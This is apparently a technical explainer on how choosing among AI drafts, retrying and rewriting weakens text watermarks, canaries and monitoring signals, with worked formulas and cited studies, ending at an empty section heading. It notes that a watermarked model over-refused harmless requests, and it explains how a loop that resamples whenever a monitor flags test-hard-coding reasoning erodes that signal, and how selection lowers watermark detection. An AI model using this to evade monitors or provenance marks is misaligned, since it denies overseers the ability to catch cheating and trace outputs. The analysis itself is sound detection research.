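# How choosing among AI outputs affects watermarks, canaries and monitoring signals

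## Embedded markers and the loops that choose among outputs

Developers of AI systems often place a marker in or around an output so that someone can recognise it later. The marker may be a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in generated text that anyone with a secret key can test for. It may also be a canary, a distinctive string or record planted so that its later appearance reveals copying, leakage or use in training. Monitoring signals also count as markers. They are features of an output, or of the reasoning a model writes before answering, that a monitor relies on to raise an alarm. Many AI systems generate several candidates and keep one, or revise and retry until a check accepts the result. Such a loop can change which markers reach the reader, even if nobody intends to remove them.

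Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how its software reads dates. The agent's model writes a patch, comments and a note explaining the change, all watermarked. The agent runs the project's tests, two fail, and it tries again with the error messages added to its prompt. The fourth attempt passes. A second model, from another vendor, tidies the comments and shortens the note, and the agent merges everything into code that people wrote over ten years. Meanwhile, a monitor reads the first model's reasoning for signs of cheating on the tests, and security staff have planted a fake database password in a configuration file to catch leaks. Which of these markers still work when the code ships? Parts of this pipeline are already on sale. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Code, the company's coding agent, among the products whose text carries a watermark.

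Providers mark text partly for their own purposes, such as keeping a model's output out of later training data and catching rivals who train on it (Sander, Chang and colleagues, *TextSeal*, 2026). EU law also requires marking. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the AI Act has obliged providers since 2 August 2026 to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Jarovsky (2026) noted that day, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, that the grace period had ended, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) clarify that source code is exempt, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI translations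 and light editing among the other exemptions.

### How three text watermarks work

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. Most current watermarks alter how that token is drawn.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list scheme. Before each token is drawn, the software hashes the preceding token, turning it into a number by a fixed rule, and uses that number to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to each green token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and draws as usual. With δ = 2, the odds of drawing any green token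 rather than any red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If γ is 0.25 and the model had given every token the same probability, the chance of drawing a green token rises from 25 percent to 71 percent.

Detection needs the hash rule but not the model. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

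The z-score is the number of green tokens above the expected count, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. One example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues has 36 tokens at γ = 0.25. An unmarked text of that length should contain about 9 green tokens, but this one has 28, so z = (28 − 9) / √6.75, or about 7.3. They put the probability of such a count arising by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion.

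A detector flags a text when its score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags, which in theory is about 3 in 100,000 at a threshold of z = 4. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of marked texts it fails to flag. In a trial on texts of 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 percent of marked texts at z = 4, a miss rate of 1.6 percent. (*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU's transparency code also set their threshold for short texts at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words.) Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, in which the model had little freedom in choosing its words and the watermark could therefore do little to influence them. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over the next-token probabilities, and it is zero when one token is certain, as "Obama" nearly is after "Barack".

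The theoretical false positive rate assumes that each token gives independent evidence. Repeated phrases, which are common in code, violate this assumption because they get the same colours every time. Detectors can correct for this by counting each distinct sequence only once. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) also tried 50 keys for each scheme and kept the one whose results on unmarked text best matched the theory.

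Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a different approach in 2022, which researchers now call Gumbel-max sampling. It keeps the model's probabilities but replaces the sampler's random draw with a keyed function. The function takes the last few tokens and gives every candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v. Suppose the model gives "quick" a probability of 0.6 and "fast" 0.4, and the function gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The software picks "fast", despite its lower probability, because 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41 is larger than 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32. Over many keys, it picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues proved this for the same rule in logarithmic form in *Robust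 Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023).

Sander and colleagues explain that a detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have R close to 1, so their terms are large; the R of 0.7 above contributes 1.2. In unmarked text the terms average 1, so 400 tokens should score about 400, give or take 20. A much higher total indicates the mark.

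The key and the preceding tokens fix every R, so the same prompt under the same key always yields the same text. A loop that requests eight drafts therefore gets one draft eight times. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, had to add some randomness before they could choose among outputs, and Sander and colleagues get variety by switching at random between two keys. A retry loop that adds an error message to the prompt partly avoids the problem because the new prompt shifts the model's probabilities, although the R values for any given run of tokens stay the same.

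*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens seed m functions, each of which assigns every token a 0 or a 1. With m = 3, the sampler draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the model's own probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners are paired and compared using the second function, and the two finalists are compared using the third. The winner becomes the next token.

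The detector averages the 0s and 1s over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5. When two different tokens compete, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so these rounds push the average towards 0.75. A round between two copies of the same token adds no signal. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the expected average as (3 − C)/4, where C is the chance that the two tokens are the same. They cite a detection rate of 85 percent on 400-token texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 73 percent for the best earlier method. The miss rate of 15 percent is higher than the 1.6 percent above, but the models and texts differ, and the green-list scheme gets its stronger signal by altering what the model writes.

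Researchers call a watermark biased if it alters the model's output distribution in this way, and unbiased (or distortion-free) if the distribution stays the same when averaged over keys. The green-list scheme is biased because, even averaged over keys, it moves some probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Gumbel-max is unbiased, as is SynthID-Text with two tokens per match. With more than two, SynthID-Text becomes biased and easier to detect.

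A guarantee "averaged over keys" may cover a single token or a single text without covering a batch of texts from the same prompt, which is what a loop chooses from. Gumbel-max is the extreme case, where each draft on its own looks like an ordinary sample but eight drafts together plainly do not. Verma and colleagues' conclusion that distortion-free watermarks are incompatible with choosing among candidates fits Gumbel-max with one key, but it is too broad. SynthID-Text draws its tournament entrants at random, so it supplies varied drafts, though Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge somewhat less variety than without the watermark. The difference matters in practice because Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of the same method.

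### Canaries and monitoring signals

In its simplest form, a canary can be detected without statistics, by checking whether a particular string appears. Canaries have several uses. Benchmark creators, who build the standard test sets for AI models, put the same long random identifier in every file so that developers can filter those files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the identifier was probably trained on files that contain it. Chatbot operators hide a random token in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not see, and scan replies for it to catch leaks. Security staff plant fake credentials, such as the database password above, that give no access but send an alert when someone tries them. Privacy auditors insert invented records into training data, then test statistically whether the trained model assigns them a higher probability than similar records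 left out of training.

Canaries also differ in where the evidence appears. A prompt-leak token has to be in the text the system returns, so a loop that picks another draft can drop it. A benchmark string or an audit record shows up in a later model trained on the text. A fake password triggers an alert when somebody uses it, wherever the string has been copied.

Unlike watermarks and canaries, monitoring signals don't have to be planted. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will hard-code the answer a test expects, a monitor, often another model, can raise an alarm on that sentence. The signal lasts only as long as the model keeps writing such things down. If the alarm sends the output back for another try, the loop is selecting on the signal the monitor depends on, whereas a test suite that selects among watermarked outputs has no access to the watermark key.

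### Loops and selectors

A selector picks among candidates. It can be a reward model (a model that scores outputs by how much people would like them), a test suite, a judge model, or a person comparing drafts. In best-of-n, the system generates n complete candidates and returns the one a scorer ranks highest. Verma and colleagues did this with watermarked answers, using a reward model to choose from two candidates and from four. Reranking is the broader practice of reordering existing candidates, often with a slower and better scorer than the one that produced the list.

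Other loops choose before a text is complete. Beam search keeps, for example, five partial texts, extends each by several possible tokens, keeps the five best results and repeats. Tree search also scores unfinished work, but it branches at larger steps, such as a line of reasoning or an edit to a file. It can return to an earlier branch when a later one scores poorly.

A retry loop regenerates or revises an output until a check accepts it. If the check only passes or fails each output and every attempt starts from scratch, the loop gives the same distribution of results as generating a large batch and picking one passing draft at random. The two methods are no longer equivalent if the loop feeds the error message back to the model, because each attempt then depends on the last.

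Most selectors are key-blind, meaning they have no access to the watermark key or the detector, but there are exceptions. Fernandez and colleagues ran beam search in two ways, ranking partial texts either by the model's original probabilities or by the probabilities after watermarking. The second ranking depends on the key and favors texts that carry more of the mark. They also tested WaterMax, which generates several versions of each chunk of text and keeps the one with the highest detection score. SynthID-Text's tournament is also a selector that uses the key, but it selects individual tokens.

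### Selection, rewriting and mixing

Selection returns one candidate exactly as the watermarked model wrote it. If four drafts have z-scores of 5.2, 6.1, 7.3 and 8.0, a selector can return any of them, but it cannot return a draft that scores 3. It can favour the lower scores if the quality it selects for happens to correlate with weak marks, and a loop that makes hundreds of attempts has a wider range of scores to choose from.

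Rewriting has no such lower limit. It replaces marked tokens, and it also damages the watermark in the tokens that follow, because the hash ties each token to its predecessors. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token text produced under a strict version of their scheme, with γ = 0.5 and no red tokens. Its z-score starts at about 32. An editor without the key who changes 200 tokens creates about 200 red tokens, half at the changed positions and half just after them, and the score falls to about 19. An editor who knows the lists can create 400 red tokens, but even then the score is about 6.3.

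Longer hash windows make a watermark more fragile. Under SynthID-Text's window of four, a token still provides evidence of the watermark only if it and the four tokens before it are all unchanged. If an editor changes a fifth of the tokens at random, about 33 percent of tokens meet that condition (0.8⁵), compared with 64 percent under a window of one (0.8²).

Mixing leaves the marked tokens alone and surrounds them with unmarked text. If the 36-token passage from before, with its surplus of 19 green tokens, is pasted into 324 tokens of human writing, the surplus stays at 19 on average. But the detector now divides it by √67.5 instead of √6.75, so z drops from 7.3 to 2.3. A detector that searches for the highest-scoring stretch can often still recover the signal. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) designed such a test in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*.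 They also report that with 150 marked tokens inserted into a 600-token human passage, the mixed document outscored an unmarked one more than 95 percent of the time.

Research on robustness has focused on rewriting and mixing, and few studies isolate the effect of selection. Providers' advice has the same gap. Anthropic, for example, lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation and mixing into other writing as reasons Claude's text might carry no detectable mark, but not choosing among drafts.

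The coding agent can select, rewrite and mix in one afternoon. It selects when it discards a failed patch and samples a new one, and it rewrites when it keeps the patch and changes the failing lines. If the same watermarked model supplies the new lines, they carry a fresh watermark that replaces the old one. This is re-embedding, and Fernandez and colleagues use the same mechanism deliberately to mark text that people wrote. The second vendor's model rewrites without the first vendor's key, and it may add its own watermark that the first vendor's detector cannot read. Merging the patch is mixing, and the merged file might hold forty new lines among two thousand old ones. If the detector then finds nothing in the shipped file, the result does not show which step was responsible. Measuring the effect of selection requires running the detector on the chosen draft before any other model or person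 changes it.

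## What theory says about selection and marker strength

A selector with no access to the key can still return fewer detectable texts, if the drafts it prefers happen to carry weaker marks. Probability theory limits the damage. Suppose the detector would miss a share b of the watermarked model's drafts, and a system runs best-of-n on independent drafts. The system can return a missed draft only if the batch contains at least one, and the chance of that is

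1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If a detector misses a share b of single drafts, it misses at most 1 − (1 − b)^n of texts chosen from n independent drafts, which is close to n times b when b is small. A detector that misses 1 percent of single drafts can therefore miss at most 2.0 percent of texts chosen from two drafts and 14.9 percent of those chosen from sixteen. It reaches this limit only if the selector picks a missed draft whenever one is available. If b varies from prompt to prompt, the limit still holds when calculated from the average b. The formula assumes nothing about the watermark or the scorer, so it also applies to a canary that is missing from a share b of drafts.

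### How much more likely selection can make an output

A similar limit applies to each individual output, which selection can make at most n times likelier. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula behind this limit. Suppose no two outputs tie. Let F be the probability that a fresh draft scores no higher than some output y, and F₋ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then F − F₋ is the model's probability of writing y in a single draft, and best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ. This factors into F − F₋ times a sum of n terms, each at most 1, which gives the limit. Selection can reduce an output's probability by much more than a factor of n. With sixteen drafts, an output of middling rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely, because it wins only if the other fifteen all rank below it.

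Researchers usually sum up the change in a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of an output's new probability over its old one, averaged over the outputs that the selector returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A footnote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained summarisers on human ratings, gives the divergence of best-of-n as

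log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.19 nats for two drafts, 0.64 for four and 1.84 for sixteen. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact for years.

The formula comes from ranking drafts by score and giving each a percentile v. An ordinary draft's percentile is uniform between 0 and 1, whereas the best of n has density n·vⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence between these two densities is log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence between outputs is smaller if many percentiles belong to the same output. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts the system draws. They also found that for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was too high by the time n reached 20. For long texts the formula is nearly exact.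 If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for a 200-token text when the model has any freedom in what it writes. Because the formula can be too high, recent theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses it as an upper bound.

For watermarks, it matters that these nats are the total for the whole text. A scorer needs log 2 nats, or 0.69, to settle an even choice between two words, so the 1.84 nats from sixteen drafts are enough for only two or three such choices. A 200-token text may contain dozens more. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which discusses optimisation in general, notes that reaching 10 nats by best-of-n would take about 60,000 drafts. The same post mentions a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing, and 64 drafts amount to about 3.2 nats.

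If a share w of drafts pass the check, a retry loop makes each passing draft exactly 1/w times likelier, and Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is log(1/w). With a test suite that passes one draft in sixteen, the loop makes sixteen attempts on average, as many as best-of-16, but its divergence is 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. The ceiling on the miss rate becomes b/w, where b is the detector's miss rate before selection. If b is more than one in sixteen, that ceiling is above 100 percent, and every draft that passes could be a miss.

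People compare drafts less consistently than a fixed scorer does, and inconsistent selection has less effect. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a soft version of best-of-n, which picks a draft at random but favours those with higher rewards. The divergence under this method is at most log[n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−βR))], where R is the largest possible reward and β sets how closely the choice follows the reward. With sixteen drafts and βR = 1, this bound is 0.90 nats, about half the figure for strict selection.

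### How far the average detection score moves

A ceiling describes the worst selector. To estimate the effect of a more typical one, suppose that the detection score z and the scorer's rating both follow normal distributions across drafts of the same prompt. Let z have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be its correlation with the rating. The average score of the returned draft is then

μ + ρ × σ × m_n

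where m_n is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The winning draft lies on average m_n standard deviations above the mean on the scorer's scale, and a share ρ of that lead carries over to z.

Take drafts whose z-scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and a detector with a threshold of 4. It misses 6.7 percent of single drafts. After selection, the model predicts these miss rates:

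| Drafts | ρ = +0.1 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 15% | 24% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 9.2% | 25% | 67% |

The figures account for the slightly narrower spread of selected scores. The last column equals the ceiling 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, because at ρ = −1 the selector always returns the most weakly marked draft. A system that resamples whenever a monitor flags an output comes close to this case, because it selects outputs based on the marker itself. A key-blind selector with a weak preference causes only a small change. Verma and colleagues found that best-of-2 changed miss rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, with some rising and others falling.

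The number of drafts matters much less than the correlation ρ. A selector with ρ = −1 needs ten drafts to bring the average score down from 7 to the threshold of 4. At ρ = −0.5 it needs about 450, and at ρ = −0.1 about 10⁵⁰. The normal distribution is unreliable that far into its tail, but the comparison shows why drawing more drafts is a poor way to remove a watermark.

The KL divergence gives a check that does not depend on the correlation model. If z is normally distributed, selection with a divergence of K nats can shift its mean by at most σ√(2K). This limit is 0.62σ for two drafts, 1.13σ for four and 1.92σ for sixteen, slightly above the values of m_n.

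Animal breeders use the same arithmetic. The breeder's equation, which geneticists usually trace to Jay Lush's *Animal Breeding Plans* (1937), is R = h²S, where S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the change in the next generation. Breeding for milk yield also shifts any trait that correlates with yield, such as fat content, and breeders estimate this side effect from the correlation and the intensity of selection. In best-of-n, the intensity is m_n, and h² is 1 because the system returns the chosen draft word for word.

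George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970) led to a more general statement, the Price equation, which needs no normal distribution:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

In biology, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between offspring and parent. In best-of-n, w is 1 for the chosen draft and 0 for the others, so the covariance term is the effect of selection. The term with Δz is the effect of any later edits by another model, and it is zero if the system returns the draft unchanged. The equation separates these two effects, provided someone runs the detector before and after the edit.

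Verma and colleagues apply the normal model to the reward. They prove that best-of-n raises the average reward by at least 0.68σ√(log n), where σ is now the standard deviation of the reward. The bound is exact for two drafts, but for sixteen it gives 1.13σ, when the true value is 1.77σ. They also call it tight for large n, which is wrong because m_n approaches √(2 log n), about twice 0.68√(log n). Using their constant to predict the shift in a watermark would underestimate the shift by more than a third at n = 16.

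The ρ in the formula is the correlation between score and marker strength among drafts of one prompt, which can differ from the correlation across a whole dataset. For example, essay prompts produce long, strongly marked answers, and factual questions produce short, weakly marked ones. If raters also score factual answers higher, the pooled data will have a negative correlation, even though a selector only chooses among drafts of the same prompt.

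### What a key-blind selector can act on

A key-blind scorer uses only the text, so ρ can differ from zero only if something visible in the text predicts the detection score. For Gumbel-max, we can work out exactly what predicts it if we assume for now that every draft gets fresh random numbers.

Suppose the model gives token v probability p, and the keyed function gives it the number R_v = r. Token v is chosen if r^(1/p) is larger than R_u^(1/p_u) for every other token u, where p_u is u's probability. This means that each R_u must be below r^(p_u/p). Because the R values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of this for a single u is r^(p_u/p). Multiplying these chances over all the other tokens, whose probabilities add up to 1 − p, gives r^(1/p − 1). The average of this over r is p, so v is chosen as often as the model's probabilities specify. When v is chosen, R_v has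 the density (1/p)·r^(1/p − 1).

This is also the density of the largest of 1/p uniform random numbers. A winning token with p = 0.5 has an R value that behaves like the larger of two random numbers, and one with p = 0.25 like the largest of four. The detector converts each R into −ln(1 − R), which turns a uniform number into a random waiting time with an average of 1. The longest of k such waits averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, the k-th harmonic number. (With k clocks running, the first rings after 1/k on average, the next after a further 1/(k − 1), and so on up to the last.) A chosen token of probability p therefore has an expected score of H(1/p), where

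H(x) = Σ (1/j − 1/(j + x)), summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

extends the harmonic numbers to values of x that are not whole. Sander and colleagues, who restate the proof, credit the result to Aaronson and Kirchner. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) derives the distribution of R in the same way.

A token with p = 1 has an expected score of H(1) = 1, the same as unmarked text, so it contributes no evidence. The expected score is 1.15 at p = 0.8, 1.5 at p = 0.5 and 2.93 at p = 0.1. The z-score is (average score − 1) × √T, where T is the number of tokens. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) describes this test but recommends an exact gamma distribution instead of the normal approximation for short texts. For 200 tokens, the expected z-score is 7.1 if every chosen token had a probability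 of 0.5, but 2.1 if every one had a probability of 0.8. At 0.8, a text would need about 2,200 tokens to reach 7.1.

Two texts with the same length and token probabilities have the same expected score, even if they differ in style, accuracy or tact. A selector without the key can therefore affect detection only through length and predictability. The rest of the variation in z comes from chance in the random numbers, which the selector cannot detect from the text. At p = 0.5, this chance variation gives z a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the overall standard deviation is 2, as in the example above, chance accounts for nearly a third of the variance, so ρ cannot fall below about −0.83 for any selector without the key.

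The earlier choice between "quick" (probability 0.6) and "fast" (0.4) shows the effect of predictability. The expected scores are 1.36 for "quick" and 1.68 for "fast", so the expected score falls by 0.32 each time selection replaces "fast" with "quick". If a text consists of 200 independent choices like this one, and a selector returns the most predictable of sixteen drafts, the share of likelier words rises from 60 percent to about 66 percent, and the expected z falls only from 6.9 to 6.6. Real drafts can differ more in predictability than this, because one may consist largely of stock phrases while another of the same length does not.

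Verma and colleagues tested whether reward models favour predictable text by returning the draft with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this did not raise the reward with the green-list watermark and raised it only marginally with Gumbel-max, and drawing more drafts did not help. Because correlation is symmetrical, choosing by reward should also have little effect on perplexity. This evidence covers one kind of scorer on conversational prompts, and selecting with a test suite could have a different effect.

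Length is a more likely link between selection and marker strength. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports how often two measures agree on which of two summaries is better, where 50 percent means no relation. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the rule "longer is better" on 54 percent of pairs from a small supervised model and 60 percent of pairs from a larger one. Its agreement with the log-probability of the summary ranged from 62 percent down to 45 percent, depending on which model had written the pairs, so even the direction of the preference changed. The length and log-probability figures are not independent, because every extra token lowers a text's log-probability.

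A scorer that agrees with length 60 percent of the time has a correlation of about 0.32 with it, if both measures are normal. If drafts average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, a draft one standard deviation longer than average is 20 percent longer. Because z grows with the square root of length, its z is about 10 percent higher, or 0.7 points in the running example. Length then has a correlation of 0.35 with z. If the scorer is related to the mark only through length, it has ρ = 0.32 × 0.35, or about +0.1, so its preference for longer text slightly helps detection. A selector that always returns the shortest draft has ρ = −0.35, and with sixteen drafts it would raise the miss rate from 6.7 percent to about 18 percent. A loop that rewards brevity is therefore a greater risk to the watermark than a typical reward model, even though it has no more information about the key.

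Similar reasoning applies to the first round of SynthID-Text's tournament. A match between two copies of the same token adds no signal. A winning token of probability p faced a copy of itself with probability p, so its expected value is (3 − p)/4, and predictable words again carry less signal. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Haste, Less Speed* that the average of this value over all tokens cannot exceed 3/4 − e^(−E)/4, where E is the entropy in nats. They also prove that the expected signal never increases from one round to the next, because each round leaves less freedom in the choice of token for later rounds.

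### Words that a biased watermark forces in

A biased watermark also changes word choice, which the scorer can react to. Consider a green-list watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, at a point where the model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest over many others. The likeliest word is red three times in four. When it is, the green alternatives together have a probability of about 0.05 in the original model. The watermark raises this to 0.28 and lowers the likeliest word's probability from 0.8 to 0.61. Drafts with many such substitutions have higher z-scores. If the substitutes read worse, the scorer prefers drafts with fewer of them, and ρ is negative even among drafts of equal length.

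Verma and colleagues found that average reward fell steadily as they raised δ, which fits this account. They explain that the colours are independent of meaning, so a word that matters to a safe refusal, such as "dangerous", may land on the red list. But they compared different watermark strengths, while a selector chooses among drafts written at a single strength, and their results don't give the correlation among such drafts. Two drafts from the same prompt may differ far more in content than in the number of awkward substitutions, in which case ρ would be close to zero even though watermarking lowers average quality.

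The version of Gumbel-max that Verma and colleagues use for choosing among drafts is also biased. It replaces the winner-takes-all rule with an extra random draw weighted by the keyed scores, so that repeated requests give different texts. A token with a probability of 0.9 then appears only about 82 percent of the time, and less likely tokens appear more often than their probabilities imply. The ranking of tokens by probability stays the same, but the harmonic-number result no longer applies exactly, and a scorer that penalizes unlikely tokens has more of them to reject.

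### Drafts that share a key

The calculation for Gumbel-max assumed fresh random numbers for each draft. In practice a provider may use one key for all drafts, so the numbers repeat wherever two drafts contain the same run of preceding tokens. Such repeats are common in short answers and boilerplate code but rare in long texts, which diverge early.

Selection can also weaken the mark when drafts share a green list. Suppose sixteen drafts reach a point where the preceding token is the same in all of them and the model is evenly split between two words. With a green-list watermark at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, an ordinary draft has a green word there 69 percent of the time. If the scorer always favors one particular word, most batches will contain that word even when it is red. The share of green words in the selected drafts then falls to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent of unmarked text, because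 the choice depends on the scorer's preference and hardly at all on the key. Sixteen drafts are enough to settle only two or three choices in this way, so a long text loses little of its mark, but a short answer may have only a few choices in it.

Shared keys can also affect the quality of the result, and researchers have a formal guarantee against that. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BiMark*, restate a definition that they credit to Hu and colleagues. A watermark is n-shot undetectable if, for any prompt a and any n texts x₁, …, xₙ,

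P(x₁|a) × … × P(xₙ|a) = average over keys k of [P_k(x₁|a) × … × P_k(xₙ|a)]

Here P is the ordinary model and P_k is the watermarked model with key k. The left side is the chance that the ordinary model writes these n texts in n independent attempts, and the right side is the chance that the watermarked model does so using one key throughout. Gumbel-max with a single key already fails at n = 2, because its two drafts are always identical.

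The guarantee extends to selected texts because the selector's only input is the batch. If batches have the same distribution with and without the watermark, the selected texts do too. A company that runs best-of-n on such a model gets answers of the same quality as it would without the watermark, whichever reward model or test suite it uses, as long as the selector lacks the key.

N-shot undetectability does not guarantee that a detector with the key will find the watermark. "Undetectable" refers to people without the key, and the definition does not mention a detector, so a model with no watermark satisfies it perfectly. Under an n-shot undetectable scheme, a selector can still favour short or predictable drafts and so return weakly marked text more often.

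The usual way of achieving the guarantee can reduce the signal. According to Feng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues keep a record of contexts and watermark a token only if the tokens just before it form a new context. Otherwise, the token is sampled without a mark. For the guarantee to cover a batch, this record has to carry over from one draft to the next. Later drafts then repeat contexts from earlier ones, so fewer of their tokens carry the mark. If half the contexts in a 200-token second draft have occurred before, its expected z at p = 0.5 drops from 7.1 to about 3.5. For the same number of drafts, a retry loop is affected more than a best-of-n system, because it always returns its last draft, while best-of-n returns early and late drafts equally often.

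### When only one answer is left

The main theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) concerns attackers who rewrite a text many times, but the paper also describes a thought experiment about constraints. Suppose a prompt has N good responses, and an attacker adds the condition that a hash of the response, read as a number between 1 and 2²⁵⁶, must be smaller than 2²⁵⁶/N. Each good response meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does. If exactly one does, a model that still answers well has to give that response, which leaves no room for a watermark. Exactly one response qualifies only about 37 percent of the time, but the attacker could change the hash and try again, and could find a suitable N by trial and error.

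Zhang and colleagues stress that their actual attack works differently, and that models in November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions. An AI agent today can run a hash function as a program, but it would still have to meet the prompt's condition by retrying, writing and testing about a million good drafts if N were a million.

Ordinary constraints narrow the choice more gradually. If each requirement rules out half of the remaining good answers, twenty requirements reduce a million to about one. A strict output format, a fixed interface and a long list of tests all narrow the choice, though many valid programs usually remain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a maths problem with only one solution and only one accepted way of writing it.

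Fresh random numbers cannot preserve the watermark when only one answer is valid. Every draft that gives that answer has the same tokens in the same order, so it gets the same numbers under a given key. If the loop returns that answer whatever the key is, the answer carries no information about the key. Averaged over keys, the detector then flags it at its false positive rate, as often as it would flag the same answer written by a person.

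## Experiments that choose by reward or preference

A selector that doesn't know the watermark key can still weaken the watermark, by an amount that depends on whether the drafts it prefers tend to carry weaker marks. Theory cannot determine whether they do, but Verma and colleagues tested it by having a reward model choose between two watermarked answers to each of 1,024 prompts, then running the watermark detector on the chosen answers.

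### Resampling as a repair

The main finding of that study is that watermarking changes how a model behaves, and detection was a side question. When asked how to get a credit card in a dog's name, an ordinary LLaMA-8B model replied that this was highly unlikely to work. The same model with a green-list watermark listed the requirements, starting with a valid identification number for the dog.

Verma and colleagues looked for such changes in four small models. They measured truthfulness, responses to 3,819 mostly harmful requests, and refusals of 680 harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Truthfulness fell in all four models, and fell further with the green-list watermark than with Gumbel-max. LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers, while Phi-3-Mini gave fewer, largely because it had become more cautious in general. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2 percent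 with the green-list watermark and 43.5 percent with Gumbel-max.

The paper's remedy, Alignment Resampling, is best-of-n with a reward model as the scorer. The experiments mainly used ArmoRM, and repeating the safety and truthfulness tests with Skywork-Reward-V2 gave similar results. With four drafts, all four watermarked models were about as truthful as they were without a watermark, or more so.

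The square-root bound on the reward explains why so few drafts are enough. If the watermark lowers the average reward by ε, the selected answer beats an ordinary unwatermarked answer by at least

0.68σ√(log n) − ε

on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. For two drafts the first term is 0.56σ, so picking the better of two makes up for any loss of up to about half a standard deviation. The result also assumes that rewards have the same spread with and without the watermark. Measured rewards matched the prediction well at sampling temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 and less well at lower ones. (Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its likeliest words.)

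The comparison favors resampling because it sets the best of n watermarked drafts against a single unwatermarked one. An unwatermarked model that also drew two drafts would gain the same 0.56σ and stay ahead by ε, so resampling offsets the loss from watermarking but doesn't eliminate it.

Verma and colleagues add a random draw to Gumbel-max so that it can produce different drafts. Each token v gets a weight of p_v / (−ln R_v), and the draw picks a token with probability proportional to its weight. In the earlier example, "quick" has a weight of 0.87 and "fast" has 1.12, so the modified rule picks "fast" 56 percent of the time, while the original always picks it. Two drafts can therefore differ at this word, and after that their keyed numbers differ too because the preceding tokens are different.

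The extra randomness weakens the watermark before any selection takes place. When two words are equally likely, the chosen token adds an average of 1.5 to the detection score under the original rule and about 1.37 under the modified rule. Unmarked tokens add 1 on average, so the change removes roughly a quarter of the signal in this case.

### Detection after choosing between two drafts

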